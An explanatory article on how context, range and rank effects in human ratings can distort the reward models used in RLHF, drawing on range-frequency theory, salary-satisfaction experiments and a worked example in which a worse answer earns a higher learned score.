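# Context and range effects in human ratings used to train reward models

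## How human ratings become a reward model

A context effect in human ratings is a change in an item's score, or in how often raters choose it, caused by the other items they see or have in mind. A competent answer to a medical question might earn 4 out of 5 among careless answers and 3 out of 5 among excellent ones. In range-frequency theory, one of several psychological models of such effects, an item's rating depends on where it lies between the best and worst items in the set and on its rank in the set.

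In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers pay people to judge a language model's answers. They use those judgements to build a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If a rater's judgement depended partly on which other answers were on the screen, the reward model's training data will reflect that dependence.

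### From a prompt to a trained system

The historical example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *The RLHF Book*, researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook, still treats InstructGPT's recipe as canonical. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from a language model that had already learned from human-written examples how to respond to a request. They gathered about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and sampled several answers to each. About 40 contractors judged the answers.

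For each prompt, a contractor scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about each answer's faults, and then ranked the whole set from best to worst. The labels for the reward model came from the ranking. Contractors could declare ties, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

The next stage produced the reward model, a language model of 6 billion parameters with its last layer replaced so that it output a single number instead of predicting words. In the final stage, the language model being trained answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers can repeat the cycle by having raters compare answers from the improved model and fitting a new reward model to those comparisons.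 Later raters may therefore see stronger sets of answers than earlier raters did.

Current practice follows this outline, but raters usually see fewer answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a rater sees two candidate answers to a prompt and indicates the better one. In many interfaces, the rater also indicates how much better it is. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that almost everyone still reduces the rater's judgment to "chosen" and "rejected" for training and keeps any separate scores on the side.

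### Fitting a model to scores or to choices

Reward models learn from human judgements in one of two main forms, each with its own loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

A pointwise rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, whether or not other outputs are visible. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score of answer y to prompt x, and s for the score that the rater gave. The squared-error loss is

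loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

averaged over all the ratings. If the rater gave 3 and the model predicts 2, the loss is 1; it falls to zero when the model predicts 3. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models this way at Nvidia, on ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities.

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. It contains no number to copy, so developers need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In it the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

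P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 0.73, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 0.88. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores one answer 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose that answer and about 1.31 when the rater rejected it. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

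Developers can train on a ranking with the same loss by splitting it into pairs. A full ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair of answers. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, which is why ranking looked like an efficient way to collect data. But the 36 comparisons are far from independent, because they all come from one person's reading of one set of answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled such pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

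Splitting the ranking into pairs also removes the context of each comparison. A rater who places A above B in a set of nine could compare both with seven other answers, but the training example contains only A and B. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes an alternative, the Plackett-Luce model, which fits the entire ranking at once. It too gives each answer one fixed score, regardless of the other answers in the set.

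### What cancels and what does not

Suppose that something in the rating situation adds the same amount c to the scores of both answers to a prompt. The difference in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), which equals r(A) − r(B), so the probability does not change. Other distortions do not cancel in this way.

| Change to the scores | A | B | Difference | P(A over B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
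| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Add 3 to both | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Add 3 to A only | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Double both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

Squared error is sensitive to shifts in ratings even when the order of the answers stays the same. If raters give two answers 4 and 3 in a weak set but would have given them 3 and 2 in a strong set, both training targets are one point higher. If the same answer appears in the dataset half the time with a 3 and half the time with a 4, the best single prediction is 3.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.25 that training cannot remove.

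The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues state that, for any function f(x) of the prompt alone, the reward r + f(x) fits Bradley-Terry data exactly as well as r. A Bradley-Terry model's score of 4 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than its score of 2 on another. Wang and colleagues regard scores from models trained on ratings as comparable across prompts, and count this as an advantage of those models. But that advantage depends on raters having used the scale in the same way for both prompts, and context effects are a reason they might not have.

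A shift in ratings cancels out of a comparison only if both answers received the same shift. This is plausible for a shift in the rater's general standards when one person judges both answers in one sitting. It is much less plausible when a developer takes pointwise ratings from different sittings and later turns them into pairs. If A was rated 4 in a set of weak answers and B was rated 3 in a set of strong ones, A may rank above B only because of the sets they were in. For one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues turned ratings into pairs by choosing the answer with the higher helpfulness score and discarding ties. Their raters had scored the two answers one after the other, which makes a common shift more likely.

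### Where the comparison items come from

The most obvious context for a rating is the set of answers on the same screen, and the size of that set has varied a good deal. Early RLHF work on language models in 2019 had raters choose among four answers, and work on summarisation then moved to pairs (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023). InstructGPT used up to nine. Some teams have tried to remove this context. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, Nvidia collected four answers per prompt and had each one rated independently, partly because the work then grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible comparisons grows with its square.

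The successor dataset reversed that choice. Its raters scored two answers to the same prompt in sequence. Wang and colleagues explain that this gave better-calibrated scores, since an answer that is much better than the other should score much higher. They deliberately added context to make the gap between the two scores more reliable. This may not have made the overall level of the scores more reliable, which matters because a reward model trained with squared error learns to match that level.

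Items rated earlier in the session are also part of the context. A rater who has just read twenty poor answers may judge the next one by a lower standard, even when answers are shown one at a time.

Raters also compare answers with ones they saw before the session, such as answers from the chatbots they use at home, from last month's project, or from the examples in their training material. These earlier comparison items are called residual context. Two raters who see the same things in a session can still have different residual contexts, and the dataset will normally contain no record of them.

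These contexts act together, but some of their effects cancel more readily than others when a rater compares two answers. A run of weak answers earlier in the day may raise the ratings of both answers in the next pair by about the same amount, which leaves the choice between them unchanged. A third answer on the same screen can favour one of the pair, for instance by making a particular fault in the other more noticeable, and that effect remains when one rating is subtracted from the other.

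### Severity, position and random error

Ratings of the same answer can also differ because of rater severity, a person's general tendency to score low or high regardless of the other answers. To measure severity, an experimenter gives different people the same set of answers in the same order. To measure a context effect, the experimenter keeps the answer fixed and changes the items around it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because someone whose past experience (the residual context) is full of excellent answers will look like a severe rater. The difference shows only when the rater's experience changes and their standards change with it. When one person judges both answers in a comparison, a uniform severity cancels out because it shifts both scores equally.

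Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in an unchanged set, such as on the left or right, or first or second. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The raters may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have produced more of the second answers. These figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but swapping the order for half of the raters would. Position bias favours only one answer in a pair, so it does not cancel within the pair, but random ordering balances it across many pairs.

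Random error is the variation in a person's verdicts when they judge the same answer in the same set more than once. Human ratings contain a lot of it. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements per task and removed tasks with wide disagreement or no clear winner.

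More raters and stricter filtering reduce random error, but not a context effect that the raters share. Three people who see the same mediocre answer beside the same terrible one may all score it generously, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality. A large context effect can therefore occur with high agreement. It can also occur when raters disagree because the rest of their context differs, and developers discard the disagreement as noise.

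### One answer in, several answers judged

The central difficulty is that a rater judges an answer among others, while the standard reward model receives one prompt and one answer and returns one number. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual theoretical assumption that each combination of prompt and answer has a fixed but unknown human reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models, since the reward is the same whatever alternatives were available. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives the rater saw.

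Because the reward model's input omits the context, the model cannot correct for it. The harm depends on how the contexts are distributed. If every answer were equally likely to appear in weak and strong sets, the model would learn something like an average over sets, which might be good enough. Problems arise when the sets vary systematically. Suppose a team collects ratings of cooking answers early, from a weak model, and ratings of programming answers later, from a strong one. Raters who grade each answer relative to the other answers they see will give similar scores in both batches, and a model that fits those scores will rate cooking answers too generously compared with programming answers. Pairwise training avoids this particular error because it never compares a cooking answer with a programming answer, but it is still vulnerable to any distortion that changes the gap between two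 answers to the same prompt.

Scalar reward models of this kind are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe for a language model, uses an existing open reward model and no newly collected human labels for this stage. It warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Reusing a reward model also means reusing the contexts its original training data came from, usually without knowing what they were.

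Some developers have begun to give the reward model a second answer for comparison. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. It takes two candidate answers, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them, and training compares all pairs of answers sampled for a prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a variant in which the reward model compares every answer to a prompt with the same answer from another company's model. These designs put an on-screen context back into the input, but not the rater's session and residual context. A fixed comparison answer at this stage also cannot correct judgements that people made earlier with other answers in view.

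## Salary judgements and the range-frequency model

A competent answer may look better among careless ones, and how much better could depend on the average quality of the other answers, on the best and worst of them, or on how many of them it beats. Psychologists have separated these possibilities most clearly in studies of pay, because an experimenter can hold one salary fixed to the dollar while changing what the colleagues earn, and nobody can control the quality of a medical answer that precisely.

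*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) compared six theories in two experiments. The main ones were Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, decision by sampling, and Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory.

### Comparison with an average

Helson proposed adaptation-level theory in 1947. In this theory, a person judges each item against an adaptation level, which is a weighted average of everything of the relevant kind they have met, recently or long ago. An item at that level seems average. For physical quantities Helson averaged logarithms, so objects of 100 and 400 grams, counted equally, give a level of 200 grams rather than 250.

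The theory allowed for residual context from the start, because the average includes remembered items. In 1963 Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people of different ages when an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about 10 put middle age at 36 on average, college students put it at 41, and people in their seventies put it at about 49. A weighted average of the respondents' own ages and the ages presented in the experiment could fit these answers.

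A theory in which context affects ratings only through the average of the set predicts that an item will get the same rating in any two sets with the same average. If one set has a higher average, every item the two sets share should get a lower rating in that set. A change of context that raised the ratings of some shared items and lowered those of others would therefore contradict the theory.

### Comparison by rank alone

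Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, proposed a model with no internal scale of value. A person judging an amount compares it with other amounts drawn from the current situation and from memory, and notes only whether each is larger or smaller, so a wage $10 lower counts the same as one $10,000 lower. The subjective value of the amount is its relative rank, the share of those other amounts that are smaller. A wage higher than two of the sampled wages and lower than three has a value of 2/5.

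The model was kept this simple because of a finding from the psychology of perception that people are good at telling two stimuli apart but bad at estimating the magnitude of either. The model also explains why extra money has diminishing value, which economists usually have to assume. Stewart and colleagues examined a year of payments into accounts at a large British bank and found many small payments and few large ones. A payment of £1,000 outranks more of these than a payment of £500 does, but not twice as many, so its subjective value in the model is less than twice as great.

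### Range and rank together

Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in the 1960s as an alternative to Helson's theory. Researchers tested it mostly on physical judgements, such as the size of squares and the heaviness of lifted weights, because people are less likely to bring very different standards to the size of a square than to their own income.

Suppose someone has to sort squares into five categories from "very small" to "very large". They might divide the range between the smallest and largest squares into five equal parts, or they might use all five categories equally often. Both methods give the same ratings if the sizes are spread evenly, but if most of the squares are small, using the categories equally often spreads the small squares over several categories, and a smallish square ends up as "medium". Parducci proposed that people compromise between these two tendencies. The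 tendency towards equal use may be efficient, since putting most of the items in one category gives little information about any one of them.

The version that Birnbaum and Rouvere use has four steps. Write u(x) for the context-free value of an item x, meaning its value before any comparison with the other items. The range value H is the item's position between the lowest and highest values in the context:

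H = (u(x) − min) / (max − min)

The frequency value F is its relative rank among the n items, where the worst item has rank 1:

F = (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

judgement = wF + (1 − w)H

Both H and F run from 0 to 1, so the judgement does too. On a 7-point scale the predicted rating is 1 + 6 × judgement.

A range effect is a change in an item's rating that comes through H when the best or worst item changes, and a frequency effect is one that comes through F when the item's rank changes. The weight w is typically about 0.5, but Stewart and colleagues note that rank has tended to count for more when the whole distribution is conspicuous, for instance when people see all the items at once. With w = 1, the formula becomes decision by sampling if the sample consists of the items presented.

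*Utility versus pleasure* (Parducci, 2011) describes an early experiment in which undergraduates won between 1 and 30 cents of real money per trial and rated how pleasant each win was. The average win was 14 cents in both conditions compared here, but in one most wins were near the top of the range and a few were small, while in the other most were near the bottom and a few were large. With w = 0.5, the range-frequency model predicted average ratings of 0.58 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the observed averages were within 0.005 of these. Neither rank alone nor deviation from the average could produce this gap, because relative ranks average 0.5 in any set and deviations from the average always sum to zero.

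The theory also predicts that students in the first group, whose best win was 21 cents, would enjoy their winnings less if one 21-cent win were replaced with a 30-cent win. Their average rating would drop to 0.5, even though they would have more money, because every other win would now be further below the maximum.

In Parducci's study, students rated each payment as it arrived. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* points out that he never asked them how satisfied they were with the whole sequence, and did not check whether each student followed the pattern or only the average did. Smith, Diener and Wedell later asked for overall evaluations, which were also higher when most payments were near the top of the range. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite fits by Tripp and Brown in which most people's weights lay between 0 and 1, while a few people's judgements fitted rank alone or range alone.

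### Two lists with the same endpoints

In their first experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere held the salary range constant and changed the ranks. They recruited 325 people through Reddit and Twitter and randomly assigned each to one of two salary lists. Participants had to imagine that after two years at a company they had found a list of what 22 equally qualified and productive people earned for the same work. They read the list once, then saw it again and rated how happy they would be with each salary, from 1 ("Not at all Happy") to 7 ("Extremely Happy").

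Both lists ran from $40K to $52K and shared seven salaries. Each list had 15 more. In List 1, five of these were between $40K and $42K and ten were between $46K and $50K. In List 2, ten were between $42K and $46K and five were between $50K and $52K. The predictions below use the formula with w = 0.5 and u(x) equal to the salary.

| Salary | Rank in List 1 | Rank in List 2 | Predicted rating, List 1 | Predicted rating, List 2 |
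| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40K | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $42K | 7 | 2 | 2.36 | 1.64 |
| $44K | 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| $46K | 9 | 14 | 3.64 | 4.36 |
| $48K | 15 | 15 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| $50K | 21 | 16 | 6.36 | 5.64 |
| $52K | 22 | 22 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The salary of $46K lies halfway between the endpoints in both lists, so H is 0.5. It ranks 9th from the bottom in List 1, which gives F = 8/21, or 0.38, and 14th in List 2, which gives F = 13/21, or 0.62. The formula converts this difference in rank into a difference of 0.71 rating points.

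The predicted curves of rating against salary cross at $44K and $48K. List 1 ratings are higher at $42K and $50K, and List 2 ratings are higher at $46K. The observed curves followed the same pattern, crossing near $44K and $48K. The differences between the ratings (List 1 minus List 2) gave t values of 2.65 at $42K, −2.49 at $46K and 4.10 at $50K, with 219 degrees of freedom. Birnbaum and Rouvere report p < 0.01 for all three, but the value at $46K corresponds to a p of about 0.013 in a two-sided test. It is below 0.01 only in a one-sided test, which is perhaps justified because the theory predicted the direction in advance.

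The result for $46K is the one that contradicts theories based on an average. List 1 averages $45.7K and List 2 averages $46.4K, so the salary is slightly above the average in List 1 and slightly below it in List 2. Someone who compared it with the average should like it better in List 1, but people liked it better in List 2, where it ranked above more of the other salaries.

More refined theories based on the average don't explain the judgements any better. In correlation-regression theory, people judge a salary by how many standard deviations it is from the average. A change of context can then tilt the curve of judgements as well as shift it, but two such curves can cross only once. In inferred-distribution theory, people imagine a bell curve based on the average and the endpoints, and judge a salary by its rank on that curve. In ensemble theory, people compare a salary with the average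 and with the endpoint on the same side of it. Neither of these last two theories takes into account how the salaries were bunched, which people evidently noticed.

Frequency effects of this kind also occur outside pay. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked students to rate how prompt they would find feedback on their work after various numbers of days. A wait of 23 days was the second shortest on one list and the fifth shortest on another, but its distance from the average and from both endpoints was the same on both lists. Students were less dissatisfied with it when it was the second shortest. On that same list they were more dissatisfied with a wait of 49 days, as expected, because it ranked worse there than on the other list.

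### Four lists with the same ranks

The first experiment did not distinguish decision by sampling from range-frequency theory, since both predict the double crossover. The second experiment separated them by reversing the design, holding the ranks constant and moving the endpoints.

Birnbaum and Rouvere analysed ratings from 500 people, nearly all of them students at California State University, Fullerton. Four groups each rated a different list of 19 salaries. Thirteen salaries, from $42K to $50K, appeared in every list, with three salaries below them and three above. The lowest salary was either $26K or $40K, and the highest was either $52K or $70K. Participants first made four warm-up ratings that included both endpoints, so they had seen the extremes before the first few items could set their scale.

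With w = 0.5, the formula gives these ratings for three of the common salaries:

| Lowest and highest salary | $42K | $46K | $50K | Rise from $42K to $50K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $26K and $52K | 3.35 | 4.81 | 6.27 | 2.92 |
| $26K and $70K | 2.59 | 3.86 | 5.14 | 2.55 |
| $40K and $52K | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| $40K and $70K | 1.70 | 3.10 | 4.50 | 2.80 |

A lower minimum raises H for every common salary, and a higher maximum lowers it. A wider range also flattens the curve, because each extra thousand dollars is a smaller fraction of the range. The data broadly matched these predictions. Ratings were highest on the list from $26K to $52K and lowest on the one from $40K to $70K. The curve was steepest for the narrowest range and flattest for the widest, and these two curves crossed.

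Adaptation-level theory allows the curves to move up or down but not to change slope. Decision by sampling in its original form does worse, because it does not explain why the four curves differ. A salary of $46K is 10th of 19 on every list. If only rank within the list mattered, the four groups should have given it the same average rating, apart from chance differences.

In ensemble theory, an endpoint can affect only the ratings of salaries on its own side of the average. Raising the maximum from $52K to $70K should therefore affect ratings of salaries below the average only by changing the average itself, but it lowered the ratings of all 13 common salaries. The theory also predicts a sharp bend in a plot of ratings from the $40K-to-$70K list against ratings from the $26K-to-$52K list. The slope for the five lowest salaries should be more than seven times that for the five highest, but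 the points fell close to a straight line.

Birnbaum and Rouvere also count this straight line as support for range-frequency theory, and state that the theory implies it for any u(x) as long as ranks stay fixed. But the simple formula adds a rank term, which stays the same across lists, to a range term, which stretches or shrinks, so it implies an exactly straight line only if rank rises linearly with value. Rank nearly does so here because the 13 salaries are spaced almost evenly. The two lists also span similar ranges, $26K and $30K, so the formula predicts nearly parallel curves for them in any case. The straight line is therefore strong evidence against ensemble theory but fairly mild evidence for range-frequency theory.

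### Can a rank-only model explain the endpoints?

Stewart and colleagues anticipated the difficulty with range effects and proposed that people rank an item among remembered values as well as the ones in view. Suppose a person combines 20 listed salaries with 20 remembered ones spread evenly between the same endpoints. An item's rank among the listed salaries is F, its rank among the remembered ones is roughly H, and its rank in the combined sample is roughly the average of the two. A person who only ranks items would then appear to follow range-frequency theory with w = 0.5.

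That explanation works when the endpoints are fixed. It doesn't explain the second salary experiment, where random assignment should have given the four groups much the same memories. If the same remembered salaries are added to all four lists, $46K still ranks above the same number of salaries in each. To explain the result, the range of remembered salaries would have to widen when the list's range does.

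In *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness* (2011), Brown and Matthews proposed a more promising fix. They assumed that values close together are hard to tell apart in memory, so each is less likely to enter the sample. Among wages of 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25, the wage of 20 is higher than three of the other six, so its relative rank is 0.5. If each of the three crowded wages above it has only a 50% chance of coming to mind, it is higher than 3 out of an expected 4.5, which raises its relative rank to 0.67. Its position in the range is 0.75, so ranking alone has produced a judgement between rank and range. Their full model fitted earlier wage ratings about as well as range-frequency theory did, but it had more parameters.

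Birnbaum and Rouvere object that such models do not specify what happens when an experimenter moves the endpoints. Even so, the models' predictions seem to go in the right direction. If widely spaced outer salaries have a weight of 1 and all crowded ones a weight of 0.5, numbers chosen purely for illustration, the weighted rank of $46K is 0.57 on the list from $26K to $52K and 0.43 on the list from $40K to $70K. The slopes are also in the right order, steepest for the narrowest list and flattest for the widest. The second experiment therefore refutes the original rank-only model more securely than it refutes the whole family.

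Birnbaum and Rouvere object more broadly to the idea that people can judge only which of two things is greater, not by how much. When people judge differences between differences, or ratios of differences, their answers fit a single numerical scale, which would be surprising if they had no sense of distance. The dispute matters less for predicting ratings than it might appear, because both range-frequency theory and the distinctiveness model make ratings depend on where the other items lie as well as on how many are better or worse. But only range-frequency theory does this with a formula that can be worked out by hand.

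### People who brought their own scale

These results come only from participants whose ratings had a recognisable form. In the first experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere set aside 104 of the 325 participants. Fifty-seven had given every salary the same rating, including 34 who rated everything 1 and 14 who rated everything 7. Another 34 had rated everything 1 except the highest salary. The other 13 preferred a salary in the middle, perhaps because they would not want to be the best paid among equals.

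Participants' comments explain some of this. Some who answered 1 throughout wrote that nobody could live on such pay, and some who answered 7 throughout found all the salaries unbelievably high. For them, residual context outweighed the list. Others objected to unequal pay as such, a reaction to the list that none of the six theories describes. Excluding all these people makes sense if the aim is to choose between theories, since someone who answers 7 to everything provides no evidence for one theory over another. But it also means that the effect in the remaining 221 people overstates the effect in the full sample.

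The exclusions were also uneven, with 64 people removed from List 1 and 40 from List 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Among full-time workers, List 1 also happened to have more people on lower incomes, who tend to rate any given salary higher. Such an imbalance might shift the whole List 1 curve up or down, but it is hard to see how it would make the curve cross the List 2 curve twice, at the points the formula predicts.

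Even among the people Birnbaum and Rouvere kept, average ratings in the first experiment ran only from 1.6 to 5.6, whereas the simple formula predicts a range from 1 to 7. The second experiment also produced flatter curves and smaller gaps than predicted. Random error would compress averages towards the middle of the scale. Birnbaum and Rouvere also suggest that people were keeping the ends of the scale for salaries more extreme than any on the list. If so, the formula should use the endpoints of the person's effective context, which combines the list and the residual context.

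Birnbaum and Rouvere tried to estimate that context from the answers of the 191 full-time workers. They divided the workers into four income groups and looked for the range and distribution of salaries that would make the formula reproduce each group's ratings. The estimated range was about $27K to $58K for people earning under $40K, and about $39K to $69K for those earning $85K or more. The shift is in the expected direction, and the fit was close. But the fit used four adjustable numbers for each curve of seven averages, and Birnbaum and Rouvere advise caution about extending its predictions beyond the salaries they tested.

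A better approach is to ask people what they are comparing with. In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues asked students what they believed happened at other universities. Those beliefs varied widely, and a student's satisfaction depended on where they thought their own experience ranked among other students'.

The share of unusual answers in the salary experiments fits this picture. In the second experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere excluded about 16% of the university students and 20 of the 46 people recruited from Reddit. Only 5% of the students worked full time, so they may have had less experience of full-time pay to compare with the list. This is a guess, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

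### Felt value or use of the scale

All this evidence concerns the numbers people chose. Someone who rates $46K higher on List 2 might feel happier with it there, or might feel the same and choose a higher number. The difference matters when people compare two items directly, because a change in how they use numbers need not change which item they prefer.

A rating can be split into two steps, in which the item first produces a felt value and the person then converts that value into a response. Context could alter either step, and ratings of single items show only the combined result. *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) separated the steps by asking people to judge differences between items. Context should change how those differences rank if it changes felt values, but not if it changes only the conversion into numbers.

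People judged the darkness of small squares filled with dots. Six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, appeared in every set. One set added five light patterns and another added five darker ones. When people rated patterns singly, their ratings rose more from 12 to 18 dots than from 60 to 90 if the set was mostly light, and the reverse if it was mostly dark. The effect of the set was large on a scale from 1 to 100 as well as on one from 1 to 5, so it wasn't caused by having too few categories.

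Another 80 people judged either the difference or the ratio in darkness for pairs from the same sets. If the single ratings had reflected perceived darkness, the order of the differences should have reversed between the sets. The order stayed largely the same, and the darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum estimated from these judgements were nearly identical in the two sets. In this task, context had apparently changed how people used the scale without changing how dark the items looked to them.

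The result also held for a more social judgement. In Mellers and Birnbaum's *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (1983), 160 undergraduates rated the overall performance of imaginary students from one or two exam scores. The two-exam conditions shared 40 pairs of scores, and another 120 pairs made the class mostly weak or mostly strong. The shared pairs got higher ratings in the weak class. A good second exam raised ratings most after a bad first exam in the weak class, but after a good first exam in the strong class.

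Mellers and Birnbaum explained these ratings by assuming that people add their impressions of the two exam scores in the same way in both classes, then rate each total by its rank among all the totals and its position in their range. This is simpler than supposing that people combine the scores in opposite ways in different classes, as the ratings would imply if taken at face value. The model's predictions correlated 0.998 with the average ratings, and the estimated value of each exam score was virtually the same in both classes. The conclusion depends on the adding rule being right, but when they dropped that assumption and estimated the totals freely, the totals were still very nearly additive.

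Birnbaum and Rouvere recall an extreme example of the same point. When one group rates how big the number 9 is and another group rates 221, the 9 can get the higher rating. Presumably people who see 9 think of single digits, and people who see 221 think of larger numbers. The effect disappears when the same people judge both numbers, so the higher rating doesn't mean that the first group thought 9 was larger than 221.

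The same 1982 paper also contains evidence for the other side. In its third experiment, 157 students compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, and this time the other dot patterns did affect the estimated values. A pattern of 27 dots had a higher estimated darkness relative to the same circles when most of the other patterns were lighter, and the estimated differences between patterns were smaller when the patterns covered a wider range. Darkness and size have no common unit, and Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that people first judge the pattern relative to the other patterns and the circle relative to the other circles, then compare the two positions. On this account, context affects the judgements before they are compared, so comparison does not remove its effect.

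Other tasks point to changes that a rating scale alone could not produce. The main finding of *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* is that the density of surrounding values biases people's recall of an item's own value. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, people's value estimates for two good options fell as the value of a third, worse option rose. Their choices between the two good options also changed, but not in the same direction for everyone.

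Comparing salaries probably changes how people feel about their pay as well as how they rate it. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a study by Card and colleagues in which employees who learned what their peers earned could become dissatisfied with their jobs if they were below the median. Parducci regards the judgement in his formula as the pleasure itself, though he admits that it is hard to check whether ratings of pleasantness measure pleasure. The salary experiments can't settle whether comparison changes the feeling or only the rating, because participants didn't judge differences or make choices.

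The results for dots and exam scores suggest that people can largely avoid the effect of the surrounding set when they compare two items on a single quality, but the results for dots and circles suggest that they cannot when the items differ in kind. Choosing the more accurate of two written answers resembles comparing two dot patterns. Choosing between an accurate answer and a clearer one may be closer to comparing a dot pattern with a circle, and a rater's sense of what counts as very clear could depend on the other answers they have read.

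## The same two answers rated in a weak set and in a strong set

A hypothetical example shows how much of a rating can come from the other answers in the set. Each answer to a prompt has a true value, which is used as u(x) in the range-frequency formula. Answer A has a true value of 6, and answer B has a true value of 7. The rater uses a scale from 1 to 7 and follows the formula exactly, with w = 0.5. There is no residual context, so only the answers in the set form the context for each rating.

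The weak set contains answers worth 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Its range is 7 − 2 = 5, and A is 4 points above the worst answer, so A's range value H is 4/5, or 0.8. A ranks fourth from the bottom among the five answers, so its frequency value F is 3/4, or 0.75. The average of H and F is 0.775, which gives a rating of 1 + 6 × 0.775 = 5.65. B is the best answer in the set, so its H and F are both 1 and its rating is 7.

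The strong set contains answers worth 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A is now the worst answer, so its H and F are both 0 and its rating is 1. B is 1 point above A in a 4-point range and ranks second from the bottom, so its H and F are both 1/4 and its rating is 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5.

| True value | H, weak set | F, weak set | Rating, weak set | H, strong set | F, strong set | Rating, strong set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
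| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | | | |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.70 | | | |
| 6 (A) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.65 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 (B) | 1 | 1 | 7.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 8 | | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 9 | | | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.50 |
| 10 | | | | 1 | 1 | 7.00 |

B is rated higher than A in both sets, by 1.35 points in the weak one and 1.5 in the strong one. But A's rating from the weak set is 3.15 points higher than B's rating from the strong set. This reversal does not depend on w, because A's weak-set rating would be 5.8 if only the range counted and 5.5 if only rank counted, while B's strong-set rating would be 2.5 in either case.

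### What squared error learns

Suppose raters see A only in the weak set and B only in the strong set. (The arithmetic stays the same if another answer worth 7 replaces B in the weak set and another worth 6 replaces A in the strong set.) A reward model trained with squared error has zero loss on these two ratings if it scores A at 5.65 and B at 2.5. A language model trained against those scores would learn to give A, the worse answer.

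*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a low squared error limits how often a reward model puts two answers in the wrong order. The proof assumes that the scores the model is trained to match are correct. Here the two ratings are in the wrong order, so the model gets the order wrong even though it matches both ratings perfectly.

This can happen even when raters see A in both weak and strong sets. If they see B only in strong sets, A's average rating overtakes B's once about a third of A's ratings come from weak sets.

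If raters see both answers equally often in both sets, the best single prediction is 3.33 for A and 4.75 for B, which restores their order. But other answers are still out of order. The answer worth 4 appears only in the weak set, so it keeps its score of 3.70 and ranks above A. The answer worth 8 appears only in the strong set, so it keeps its score of 4.00 and ranks below B. More training cannot correct these errors, because these scores already minimize squared error on the ten ratings.

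A real reward model generalises from the text of the answers instead of storing a separate score for each one. If it could detect only quality, its scores would have to be a compromise between the two sets. A straight line fitted to all ten ratings rises by 0.60 rating points for each point of true value, compared with 1.17 in the weak set alone and 1.50 in the strong set alone. A model that followed this line would order the answers correctly but understate the differences between them. In practice, answers from different systems probably also differ in length, layout and phrasing. A model can use those features to infer which kind of set an answer came from and reproduce the distorted ratings more closely.

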